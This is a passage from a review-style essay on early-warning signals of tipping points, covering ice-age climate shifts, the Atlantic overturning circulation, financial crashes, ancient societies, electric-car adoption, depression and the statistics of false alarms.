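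Researchers have looked for early-warning signals of the warmings mainly in the oxygen isotopes in Greenland ice, which reflect temperature. Ditlevsen and Johnsen found none in 2010. In *Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (2011), Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues found weak signals when they took all the events together. Two later studies found significant signals before a substantial number of events, but only in fluctuations that lasted several decades. In 2025, a study of a newer ice core found that decadal variability had fallen before the warmings. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) describes the conclusions as "deeply divided".

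*Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (Lohmann, 2025) measured how the climate recovered from known disturbances. Sulphur in a Greenland ice core marks hundreds of volcanic eruptions, which cool the climate for a few years. Eruptions differ greatly, but the average disturbance over many of them is roughly constant. Lohmann divided each cold and each mild phase into thirds and averaged the response to the eruptions in each third, for eight measurements from the core, including oxygen isotopes, dust and sodium from sea salt. If the climate was losing stability, it should have responded more strongly and recovered more slowly in the last third.

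Before the warmings, the response to eruptions was the same in all three thirds of the cold phases, based on 526 eruptions. Before the coolings, three of the eight measurements (oxygen isotopes, dust and sodium) showed a stronger response in the last third of the mild phases, and recovery seemed to take about two years longer. The sulphur peaks were no larger than in the earlier thirds, so larger eruptions are an unlikely explanation. The result for the coolings is less certain, because the last thirds of the mild phases contain only 74 eruptions and the averages are noisy.

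Lohmann also calculated the usual indicators from the same core. Variance rose before both kinds of transition in almost all the measurements, including many in which recovery after eruptions had not slowed. Before the coolings, recovery slowed in the dust measurements but variance did not rise. If variance were a reliable substitute for recovery time, the two tests should have agreed more often.

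Changing snowfall could explain part of the rise in variance before the warmings. Snow and ice blur the climate record over a certain depth, so thicker annual layers preserve more of the year-to-year fluctuations. During an average cold phase, the layers became about 13% thicker, which Lohmann estimated could raise the variance by up to 8% without a change in the climate's stability. In the mild phases, they became about 35% thinner, which could lower it by up to 22%. The variance still rose before the coolings, so the raw figures understate the evidence there.

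The missing slowdown before the warmings doesn't refute the theory, because some eruptions may have set off a warming before the cold state had fully lost its stability, or the driver may have changed too fast for a slowdown to appear. But Lohmann concluded that these events do not confirm that variance and autocorrelation, calculated from a variable chosen in advance, reliably predict future tipping.

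### A collapse date for the Atlantic circulation

The same current system, the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), is now the most closely watched case of a possible future transition. It carries warm, salty surface water north, where the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The water has to be salty to be dense enough to sink. If rain, rivers or melting ice dilute it, the circulation weakens and brings less salt north, which weakens the circulation further. In many climate models, slowly adding fresh water eventually leads to a fold bifurcation with hysteresis.

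Researchers have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that detecting even a decline with 90% confidence takes 29 to 67 years of these measurements, or until at least 2033. Detecting early-warning signals may require far more data. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a collapse in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

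Researchers can get a longer record from sea-surface temperature data, which go back to 1870. A weaker circulation brings less heat to the subpolar gyre, a region of rotating currents south of Greenland. Researchers can therefore use the temperature there, minus a correction for global warming, as an indirect measure, or "fingerprint", of the circulation's strength. Niklas Boers reported in 2021 that this and similar fingerprints showed significant signs of declining stability.

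Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, went further and estimated when the circulation would reach its threshold. Peter Ditlevsen had also co-written the 2010 study that found no precursors of the ice-age warmings. Their model is the fold equation from earlier, with two extra constants and random shocks:

dx = [m − A(x − c)²] dt + σ dW

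The variable x is now the fingerprint, m is again the distance left to the threshold, A sets the speed of the dynamics, and c is the level at which the stable and unstable states meet. The recovery rate is now 2√(Am), so the earlier formula for the variance gives

Am = (σ² / (4 · variance))²

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated the right-hand side in rolling windows, after subtracting a linear trend from each. The best fit had Am constant until 1924 and then falling linearly to zero in 2057. A second method, which fits the whole model to the data without windows, gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. Their earlier preprint gave 2057, with an interval from 2034 to 2128.

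These dates are based on a modest change in recovery time. Before 1924, recovery took about 4 months on the fitted line. By 1995, the middle of the last 50-year window, it took about 6 months. The line must be extended another 62 years to reach the threshold.

The estimate assumes that the circulation has a fold, that it was in equilibrium before 1924, and that the driver has moved towards the threshold at a steady pace since then and will keep doing so. It also assumes that the fingerprint follows the circulation and that the shocks are independent. More persistent weather would violate the last assumption and could be mistaken for slower recovery.

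Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen obtained the confidence interval by simulating their fitted model 1,000 times and re-estimating the date from each simulation. The interval therefore measures how far chance would shift the estimated date if the model were right. They acknowledge that the real uncertainty is larger, because other mechanisms may be at work. They also can't rule out that only part of the circulation would collapse.

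Even within the model, the date depends strongly on the correction for global warming. The subpolar gyre would warm faster than the global average if the circulation stayed the same, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global average. Earlier work had subtracted it once. They chose this factor of two because it gave the best match with a separate estimate of the circulation's strength from 1957 to 2004. They also tried two other factors.

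| Global average temperature subtracted | Estimated tipping year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

Subtracting it once moves the central estimate of the threshold date 58 years later, outside the main confidence interval. All three versions indicate an approaching threshold, so this choice affects the estimated date more than the trend.

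A random shock could also tip the circulation before it reaches the threshold. In the fitted model, a 50-year window reliably detects the rise in variance only once m has fallen from 2.7 to about 1.2, which happens around 1998 if the threshold is reached in 2057. Detecting the rise in autocorrelation at that point would require a window of about 75 years. Around 2037, m falls below about 0.4, and the average wait for a random shock to tip the circulation becomes shorter than the 50-year window. A warning would therefore be useful for only about four decades.

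### When the measuring instrument changes

Both the ocean and the way people measure it have changed over 150 years. Ships once hauled up buckets of water to take its temperature, while automatic buoys now take more accurate readings. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used ocean dataset that fills gaps with the average for 1971–2000. Most of the gaps are in the early decades, when measurements were sparse, so those decades can look less variable than they were. As real measurements replace the averages, both variance and autocorrelation can rise with no change in the ocean's stability.

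Rietkerk and colleagues also produced false signals from artificial noise. When they interpolated between a growing number of data points, variance rose and autocorrelation fell. When they averaged over a growing number of series, variance fell and autocorrelation rose. Checking that both indicators rise would catch these two errors but not a third, in which the simulated instrument recorded only values above a threshold. The underlying series began to climb halfway through, so the instrument recorded more of it, and both indicators rose.

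Satellite records of vegetation have a similar problem because they often combine data from several sensors. Smith and Boers, in *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density* (2023), warn that differences in sensor noise can create false changes in resilience even after researchers have matched the averages and trends. Suppose a forest's greenness has a variance of 1 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6. An old sensor adds random errors with a variance of 1, so the measured variance is 2 and the measured autocorrelation is 0.3. If a better sensor cuts the error variance to 0.25, the measured variance falls to 1.25 and the autocorrelation rises to 0.48. An analyst who looked only at autocorrelation would wrongly conclude that the forest was recovering more slowly.

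Smith and Boers therefore recommend estimating the recovery rate in two ways and using the result only where the two agree. One estimate is the logarithm of the autocorrelation, as described earlier. The other compares V, the variance of the readings, with R, the variance left over after predicting each reading from the one before:

λ = ½ ln(1 − R/V)

The estimates agreed well in grassland and shrubland but poorly in dense tropical forest, so Smith and Boers advised caution about claims that rainforests are losing resilience.

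Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025) showed in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* that the two estimates are not independent, because calculating R already requires the autocorrelation. In a record without gaps, how closely they agree depends mostly on the size of the first reading relative to the usual fluctuations. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that the theory applies to a forest.

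Poor agreement isn't proof of the opposite, either, because gaps in the data can cause it. A single missing reading usually breaks two pairs of neighbouring readings, which affects the autocorrelation more than the variance. Liu and colleagues generated artificial series with identical dynamics and the same proportion of gaps as the satellite records for each type of vegetation. These series largely reproduced the differences in agreement between vegetation types. The poor result for rainforests may therefore be due mainly to clouds, which block the satellites' view.

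Liu and colleagues also found that outliers, such as readings distorted by haze, lower the measured autocorrelation and make a forest look more resilient than it is. A constant number of outliers could hide a real loss of resilience. But if newer sensors produce fewer outliers, measured autocorrelation would rise as the bias shrank, and a healthy forest would seem to be losing resilience.

### Detecting a trend without knowing the date

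*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (Ben-Yami et al., 2024) rejected attempts to date a collapse. The sensitivity to the warming correction supports this view, as do the changes in how the ocean was measured. Rietkerk and colleagues also point out that the indicators do not measure the distance to a threshold, so any date depends on the assumed model.

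As with the lake model, a rising trend doesn't establish that there is a fold. Rietkerk and colleagues ran a simple model of the Atlantic circulation with strong and weak salt feedbacks. The strong feedback produced a tipping point, while the weak one produced a smooth, reversible decline. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in both cases. They add that tipping is common in simple models of the circulation but rare in the most detailed ones, perhaps because the detailed models include stabilising processes that the simple ones leave out. The detailed models may also be too stable.

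Some oceanographers look for signals specific to the circulation. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in a detailed climate model and found that the results of the standard indicators depended on which stretch of the simulation they analysed. They proposed tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. This flow reaches a minimum before the collapse. If the circulation carries fresh water out of the Atlantic, any weakening leaves more of it behind, which weakens the circulation further. Estimates that combine observations with models suggest that the present circulation is heading towards tipping by this measure.

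van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, describe another possible sign. In their ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward drift since 1993, though no such jump. Signals like these are easier to interpret because they follow from a known mechanism, but their timing comes from simulations that may not match the real ocean.

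Whether the Atlantic overturning circulation is approaching a tipping point was still unsettled in 2026. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reach conflicting conclusions. Evidence that the circulation has not weakened would count against the model fitted by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, in which the circulation weakens as its recovery from disturbances slows. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether the collapses in climate simulations are lasting transitions between two stable states, since some may be temporary responses.

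*Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that warning indicators suggest a loss of stability, while recent work has identified new mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation. Climate models consistently project that the circulation will weaken until 2100. None of the latest-generation models in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's most recent assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the panel was less confident in this finding than before.

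The evidence for declining stability is therefore disputed but worth monitoring, whereas the estimated dates are too unreliable to plan around. Even if the fold model were exactly right, the date would depend on how the driver changed after 2020, which the record up to 2020 cannot show. The fitted line reaches the threshold in 2057, with about 28% of the distance remaining in 2020. If the driver had moved at half its earlier speed from then on, the circulation would reach the threshold in 2094 instead. If the driver had stopped, the circulation would never reach the threshold, though a large shock could still tip it.

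## Financial markets and human societies

Stock exchanges have recorded prices every trading day for more than a century, so markets have longer and denser records than any lake or forest. Crashes are also fairly common. If early-warning signals work in systems made of people, the evidence should be easiest to find in markets.

On the critical-transition view, a crash is a fall from a high-price state to a low-price one. One plausible feedback is that investors who bought with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. But bad news could also cause a crash in a market that had not lost any stability beforehand.

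### A century of stock-market crashes

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) looked for slowing before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They used daily values of the Dow Jones for all four crashes, two other American indices for the last three, and the main German and British indices for the last two. For each crash, they took the 1,000 trading days (about four years) up to the index's peak, removed the trend and calculated the indicators in 500-day windows. They then measured Kendall's tau over the last 250 days.

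Before the crashes in all five markets, variance rose while autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. Fast and slow fluctuations grew by similar amounts, whereas slower recovery would mainly have enlarged the slow ones. The variance formula predicts this pattern when shocks grow stronger and recovery stays the same. Guttal and colleagues reproduced it in a model with two stable states by strengthening the shocks while keeping the driver far from its threshold. They concluded that crashes are probably noise-induced.

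The flat autocorrelation is weaker evidence than it seems, because share prices may have no resting level to return to. Economists usually model the underlying value of a share as a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of the previous one. Subtracting a moving average from a random walk leaves deviations that return to zero at a speed set by the width of the moving average, so autocorrelation could stay flat even if the market became less stable. The result counts against using slowing in share prices as a warning, but doesn't rule out a loss of stability elsewhere in the market, such as in how much investors have borrowed.

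Rising variance was a better warning. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 episodes of rising variance with tau above 0.9. Five came before the four major crashes, with at least one before each, and their lead times ranged from three months to five years. Another four came before smaller crises such as the oil shock of 1973, and no known crisis followed the other seven. An investor who sold when one episode began in December 1995 would have missed more than four years of rising prices.

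Guttal and colleagues also found that variance was rising strongly in the American NASDAQ and German DAX indices in data up to September 2015. They suggested that if the rise continued for a few more months, it could indicate an impending crisis. Shares fell in early 2016, but no crash on the scale of 2008 followed.

*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) used shorter windows because the researchers expected any trend to develop over months rather than years. They analysed the last 200 trading days before each crisis with a 100-day window, and the last 500 days with a 250-day window. They also built 1,000 artificial price histories from randomly drawn daily returns to see how often chance would produce an equally strong rise. The table gives their results for autocorrelation. The TED spread is the gap between the interest rates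 that banks and the US government pay on three-month loans, and the VIX measures how much volatility investors expect.

| Crisis and series | Tau, 100-day window | Probability by chance | Tau, 250-day window | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.045 | −0.57 | 0.838 |
| Asian crisis 1997, Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.668 | 0.39 | 0.251 |
| Dot-com crash 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 | 0.900 | −0.56 | 0.825 |
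| Crisis of 2008, S&P 500 | −0.64 | 0.866 | −0.56 | 0.833 |
| Crisis of 2008, TED spread | 0.49 | 0.193 | −0.38 | 0.702 |
| Crisis of 2008, VIX | −0.60 | 0.872 | −0.51 | 0.825 |

Autocorrelation fell in nine of the twelve cases, and in three of the six series the direction of the trend depended on the window length. Only the Black Monday result with the short window was significant at the 5% level, and one such result in twelve tests would not be surprising even if there were no warning signal.

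A second apparent success was an error caused by a few extreme values early in the record. Diks and colleagues also measured mutual information, which captures non-linear as well as linear dependence between successive readings. In the TED spread, it rose strongly before 2008, with a tau of 0.77 and a p-value of 0.018, but tau fell to −0.14 after the estimate was corrected.

The rise in variance was not robust either. None of the trends in standard deviation was significant at the 5% level, although two came close. Diks and colleagues do not think this contradicts Guttal and colleagues, because the two studies used different crises, windows and smoothing methods.

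The method may suit other markets, such as housing, better than shares. House prices adjust over months, so slow recovery should be easier to see. Diks and colleagues cite Tan and Cheong, who reported critical slowing down in the American housing market before the subprime crisis. Guttal and colleagues question whether that result would hold under a wide range of settings.

### Warnings compared with ordinary turbulence

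All these studies except the 115-year search start from known crises. Bertschinger and Pfante (2020), in *Early Warning Signs of Financial Market Turmoils*, instead tested three indicators on every trading day of the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2016. They used a statistical model to date the start of each turbulent period in hindsight, which gave about one every five years. One indicator measured whether variance was growing along the accelerating curve expected near a threshold. Another was an average of recent volatility.

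Each indicator's score is how often it was higher on a day that preceded turbulence than on a day that didn't, so 50% is no better than chance. The indicator based on slowing down scored 67% one day ahead, 63% a week ahead and 53% four weeks ahead. Recent volatility scored 70%, 68% and 67% over the same periods. Turbulent days tend to cluster, so a market that has been volatile lately is more likely to stay volatile, and the theory of tipping points added nothing to this simple rule. Across 401 individual stocks, both indicators also did better than chance on average, but only for predictions one day ahead.

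The indicators worked well on data simulated from models of trading, in some cases almost perfectly. Their poor scores on real prices suggest that the models leave out something important about how crashes begin.

*The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) reports an even weaker result for small investors. It tested whether autocorrelation and variance in their daily buying and selling predicted when prices would switch from rising to falling in response to trades by large institutions. The scores were between 50.4% and 56%. The paper attributes this to herding, in which investors copy one another so quickly that no gradual change precedes the switch. The estimates were also noisy because the windows were only 20 days long.

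Some researchers instead look for changes in how markets are connected. *Systemic Risk Radar* (2025) treats stocks as a network linked by the correlations between their prices. Its warning scores changed fairly smoothly before the crashes of 2000 and 2008 but were erratic around the COVID-19 crash of 2020, which made it hard to set a fixed alarm level. This is consistent with a slow loss of stability before the first two crashes and a sudden outside shock in the third, but three crashes are too few to establish that pattern.

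### Seconds instead of days

Daily prices may be too coarse to show how a market recovers. In *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018) used a record of every trade to examine the exchange rates of the Japanese yen against the Australian dollar from 1995 to 2010 and against the Swiss franc in 2008 and 2009. They counted a signal only when autocorrelation, variance and the share of slow fluctuations all rose significantly at the same time and ended at unusually high values.

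In data recorded every 15 seconds, signals appeared up to three days before the largest crash, which took only 10 to 15 minutes on 6 October 2008. When Wen and colleagues thinned out the data, the signals became unreliable at intervals of more than about two minutes, and most of those found in the Australian dollar after 2005 disappeared at intervals of over 10 minutes. The windows in this test were much longer than three days, so only the last two of the ten indicator values included any of the warning period. This weakened the signals at every interval.

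Coarse sampling can't fully explain the missing slowdown, though by this account researchers who use daily data could easily miss a real signal. Guttal and colleagues also analysed one-minute data for several stock-market crashes and got much the same results as with daily data.

Wen and colleagues also compared how often large movements, defined as those in the top 5%, occurred with and without a recent signal. Depending on the currency pair and the indicator, they were between 1.7 and 12 times as likely after a signal as without one. Large movements occurred in at most 5% of cases without a signal, so even the best indicator was right no more than about 60% of the time. For most indicators, the figure was probably far lower.

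These figures may also be too favourable, because Wen and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on the same data. They tested significance by shuffling the detrended readings, which removes all memory from the series. Indicators from overlapping windows drift more when a series has memory, so too many chance trends probably pass this test. Diks and colleagues reshuffled returns instead of detrended prices to avoid this problem.

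*Where does the criticality live?*, the cryptocurrency study mentioned earlier, applies the same analysis to seven crashes instead of optimising it for each. The crashes occurred between 2022 and 2025 in Bitcoin perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on the price with borrowed money. If the price moves too far against a trader, the exchange forcibly closes the position. These forced sales push the price further, which triggers more forced sales. In October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within a few hours.

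Autocorrelation in the price rose before five of the seven crashes, and the rise was significant in 67% to 85% of the 39 combinations of settings. Before the other two, in February and October 2025, it was significant in 3% and 10%. Those two crashes followed sudden news about tariffs, whereas the other five developed over hours or days. The signal did appear in April 2025, when traders knew the date of a tariff announcement in advance. Theory predicts that the signal will be missing before sudden crashes, because a market that reprices within minutes has no time to slow down first. But the author proposed the distinction between sudden and gradual crashes after seeing the results, and only two of the crashes were sudden.

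No variable gave a signal before every crash, so a single case can be misleading. Before the October 2025 crash, autocorrelation rose in measures of borrowing and order flow but not in the price. That case alone would suggest that researchers had been watching the wrong variable, but the pattern in August 2024 was almost the reverse.

Before all six crashes with suitable data, the ratio of aggressive buying to aggressive selling became less variable. This was the most consistent change, although the theory does not predict it. A comparison with 300 ordinary moments in the same market showed that the pattern was very unlikely to occur by chance across all six crashes. However, two of the six looked like ordinary periods when considered individually, so the signal is too weak to use as an alarm. The price signal was not tested against ordinary moments in the same way, so its false-positive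 rate is unknown.

### Signals before ancient societies changed

Archaeological records cover centuries, long enough for a society to transform several times. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer and colleagues (2021) studied farming communities in what is now the south-western United States. They repeatedly abandoned their settlements and ways of building, and by the end of the 13th century had left much of the region.

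The data come from building timbers. Tree rings can show the exact year a tree was felled, so the number of timbers from each year gives a yearly index of construction. Scheffer and colleagues found that fluctuations in building showed signs of critical slowing down before repeated transformations. They argue that slow internal changes had made societies fragile, so that a drought they might once have survived could end a period. Archaeological evidence of growing violence, and in some cases growing inequality, supports this view.

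Dating to the exact year is rare in archaeology and avoids many of the problems with lake sediments. But construction is only an indirect measure of social stability. Builders reuse old timbers, some beams rot, and archaeologists excavate some sites more thoroughly than others. If a few large settlements replaced many small ones, construction would come in bigger bursts, which could raise the variance even if the society recovered from setbacks as quickly as before. The record also covers only a few transformations, all in one region and all known before the analysis.

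Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016), in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, studied an earlier period, from about 8,000 to 4,000 years ago. Farming had spread across Europe and populations had grown quickly, but many later collapsed. Autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions.

The population estimates depend on radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites. More people leave more remains, so a period with many dates probably had a larger population. But each date is a range of probable years, often a century or more wide. Adding up these ranges spreads every find over many neighbouring years, which makes successive values similar whatever the population did. This effect matters because its strength varies with the precision of radiocarbon dating, which changes from century to century. Downey and colleagues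 used simulations to check for this effect and for uneven sampling and preservation, and concluded that such errors were unlikely to explain the signals.

The simulations make the result more credible, but the false-positive rate is still unknown. Estimating it would require data from regions where the population grew just as fast and then levelled off.

### Electric cars and a tipping point people want

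The societies in these studies lost something they had relied on, but people also try to cause abrupt change. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, note that research on regime shifts has paid relatively little attention to people's ability to act on their own choices. A separate field studies deliberate transformations. Some researchers now speak of "positive tipping points", and the switch to electric cars is a standard example.

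In the landscape picture, the dominance of petrol cars is a valley that has been deep for a century. Better batteries and lower prices make it shallower. Each new electric car also strengthens the case for more charging stations, which make the next buyer more likely to choose an electric car. If this feedback is strong enough, the market could tip towards electric cars. As it approaches that point, temporary bursts of interest in them should take longer to fade.

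Boulton, Buxton and Lenton looked for this pattern in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point in the UK's second-hand electric vehicle market*. They used the daily share of views that electric cars received on a British car-selling website from 2018 to 2023, because they did not have a long series of sales. The share jumped when petrol ran short or became more expensive, then fell back. They reported that autocorrelation and variance rose, and interpreted this as a sign that the market was approaching a tipping point.

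This is the closest precedent for treating the spread of a technology such as AI as a critical transition, but it has several weaknesses. People can look at an advert without buying anything, so views can change much faster than purchases. The share was also growing, and if interest varies from day to day by a constant percentage of its level, a fourfold rise in a small share makes the variance 16 times as large without any critical slowing down. Autocorrelation does not have this problem if the trend has been removed properly, but it can rise simply because shocks last longer, as in the red-noise example earlier. Britain's petrol shortage in the autumn of 2021 was over within weeks, while the high prices of 2022 lasted for months, which may be why interest faded more slowly in 2022.

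A smooth rise to widespread adoption could produce the same signals, since recovery also slows before steep but reversible changes. To distinguish it from a tipping point, researchers would need to know whether electric cars would keep their share if petrol became cheap again. Rocha and colleagues add that researchers studying positive tipping points often don't ask who gains and who loses.

### Mood before depression

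Psychologists have applied the same idea to individuals. If depression is an alternative stable state, a person approaching it should take longer to recover from everyday upsets, so a bad mood would carry over from one measurement to the next.

*Critical Slowing Down as a Personalized Early Warning Signal for Depression* (Wichers et al., 2016) describes a 57-year-old man with a history of depression who rated his moods up to ten times a day for 239 days. During that time, his antidepressant dose was gradually reduced without his knowing when it changed. Autocorrelation and variance in his moods rose before his symptoms suddenly got worse.

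Few studies of people have so many readings before a transition or such a clear driver. But the study has only one participant, and the lower dose may have changed his moods directly, with no threshold involved. Later studies followed dozens of patients who were stopping medication or starting therapy. Signals appeared before some changes in symptoms but not others, and also in people whose symptoms did not change abruptly. By 2024, several of these researchers had published a review titled *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*.

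Patients also differ in which moods give a signal. An analyst who tests a dozen moods per patient will often find at least one with a rising trend, so a clinician would have to choose beforehand which to watch.

### When people respond to the decline

People who notice that something is deteriorating may act to stop it, which changes both the danger and the early-warning signal. Bauch, Sigdel and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human–environment systems*. Their model links a forest to public opinion about conserving it, with parameter values based on data from old-growth forests in Oregon. They compared it with a model of the forest alone.

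A simplified version with two equations is enough to show the mechanism:

dF/dt = F(1 − F) − h(1 − x) · F / (F + 0.1)

dx/dt = κ · x(1 − x) · (0.5 − F)

F is the share of land covered by forest, and h is the capacity to harvest it. The share of people who favour conservation is x, and the rest harvest. The first equation is forest growth minus harvest. In the second, support for conservation changes at a speed set by κ. It grows when forest cover is below 0.5, because people become concerned, and declines when cover is above 0.5, because they become complacent.

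With no conservationists, x is zero and the forest behaves like the lake. As harvesting capacity h rises from 0.2 to 0.3, forest cover shrinks from 0.77 to 0.5 and the recovery rate drops from 0.57 to 0.08. The variance therefore grows almost sevenfold, which gives a strong signal before the forest collapses when h passes about 0.3025.

Now let people respond, and raise the capacity from 0.4 to 1.2, for example through better machinery:

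1. More harvesting pushes forest cover below 0.5.
2. People notice the loss, and support for conservation grows.
3. The actual harvest, h(1 − x), declines until forest cover is back at 0.5.
4. Support stops growing. If the forest recovers further, support weakens and harvesting picks up again.

Support for conservation has to rise from 25% to 75% to offset the extra capacity, but forest cover always ends up at 0.5 and the actual harvest returns to 0.3, less than 1% below the level that would destroy the forest. Bauch and colleagues call such a system "doomed to criticality" because people relax when the forest seems safe and respond only when it is in danger.

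The signal disappears because the forest's average condition does not change. If small random shocks affect only the forest, its variance is the same at a capacity of 1.2 as at 0.4. Autocorrelation falls slightly because public opinion reacts to each deviation and shortens it. The variance is high throughout but does not rise, so an analyst whose record began after people started to respond would find no warning.

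Meanwhile the forest depends more and more on public opinion. If support for conservation vanished when harvesting capacity was 0.4, the harvest would rise to about a third above what the forest can survive. At a capacity of 1.2, it would rise to about four times that level. This growing risk would not be visible from monitoring the forest alone, but it would be if harvesting capacity and public opinion were monitored too.

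The full model also includes social pressure to agree with the majority, so opinion can tip as well. Bauch and colleagues found that the same signal could then precede either a shift to widespread conservation or the collapse of both the forest and support for protecting it. A signal of instability therefore does not show whether things are about to get better or worse.

These results come from a model, and a real public may respond too late or not at all. The response can also make matters worse. In a market, fear of a crash leads people to sell, which lowers prices, whereas concern about the forest leads people to harvest less, which helps it recover. Diks and colleagues suggest that investors who learn of an early-warning signal could panic and bring on the crisis sooner.

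## How often a warning is false

Published studies make early-warning signals look reliable. In a 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that had calculated a signal from real data. Of these, 67.8% reported success, 3.4% failure, 24.7% mixed results and 4.8% inconclusive ones (the published shares add up to 100.7%). A paper counted as a success if it identified a warning, so the 67.8% is not the share of transitions that were detected.

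Dakos and colleagues give three reasons for caution. Many of the studies used simple systems or controlled laboratory conditions. Most analyzed data from before a tipping point that the researchers already knew about. Positive results are also easier to publish than negative ones. They add that the papers used different tests and significance levels, which may have made it easier to find a significant result.

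The review recorded 65 kinds of indicator, 44 of which appeared in only one paper. The rarely used ones tended to have positive results, whereas variance and autocorrelation, the most common, had results of every kind. This may be because an indicator designed for one system works better there, but it may also be because researchers don't publish new indicators that fail their first test.

### Systems chosen because they collapsed

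Hindsight causes a statistical error. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, a 2012 paper by Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, explains it with the Californian court case *People v. Collins*. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it, and the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. The error is to treat the chance that an innocent person would match as the chance that a person who matches is innocent. The two differ because several people among millions might match.

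Suppose a researcher collects records from 20 lakes that collapsed and finds a signal in 15 of them. The chance of a signal before a collapse is about 75%. A lake manager who sees a signal needs to know how likely a collapse is after a signal. That also depends on how many lakes gave a signal and stayed clear, and the researcher has no data on those lakes.

Studying only systems that collapsed can also produce false signals. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept every parameter constant, so the population never approached a bifurcation, but 266 simulated populations collapsed by chance. For each one, they used Kendall's tau to measure the trends in variance and autocorrelation over the 500 readings before the collapse. Many of the values were much higher than in randomly chosen simulations, because the chance declines that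 led to collapse also raised the indicators. A second model gave a similar result.

They then fitted a model of a system approaching a fold to the same 266 records. The estimated speed of approach did not differ from zero in any of them, so this method gave no false signals. It tests for the specific pattern that a fold should produce, rather than for any rise in variance or autocorrelation. Boettiger and Hastings caution that it may still be vulnerable to the same bias.

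The ecologist John Drake suggested that this bias could perhaps be used to forecast chance collapses, since indicators rise before them. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the indicators rise before any large chance deviation, whether or not a collapse follows. They showed this in a system with only one stable state, and so no other state to tip into, by selecting simulations that had strayed about 3.6 standard deviations from it. Tau was again shifted towards positive values. Even when a collapse does follow, the warning is short, because large deviations, though rare, happen quickly once they begin.

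Replicated experiments avoid the fallacy because researchers analyse all the populations, including those that survive.

### Hits and false alarms

An analyst must choose how large tau has to be to count as a warning. The hit rate is the share of systems approaching a transition whose tau exceeds this threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of stable systems whose tau does. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As *Predictability of Critical Transitions* (2015) explains, random guesses lie along the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. A perfect indicator reaches the top left corner, where every transition is detected and there are no false alarms.

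The area under the curve is a common summary. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect indicator. The scores for stock-market indicators in the previous section are measured this way.

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) estimated these curves for three records: a simulated population, a water flea population from Drake and Griffen's experiment, and an Antarctic ice core covering the start of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one stable and one moving steadily towards a fold, and generated 500 artificial series from each model. They then compared two ways of telling the series apart. One used the trend in variance, and the other used how much better the fold model fitted each series than the stable model did.

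| Record | Readings | Hits at 5% false alarms: variance | Hits at 5% false alarms: model comparison | False alarms at 90% hits: variance | False alarms at 90% hits: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, variance did little better than guessing. An analyst who wanted to catch 90% of the approaching transitions would also raise false alarms for most of the stable systems. The test conditions favoured the theory, because every series that approached a transition did so through a fold with a steadily changing driver.

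Model comparison usually did much better, but it had an advantage because the series came from the same two models that it fitted. Its perfect score for the ice core shows that 121 readings are enough to tell those models apart, not that the climate was approaching a fold.

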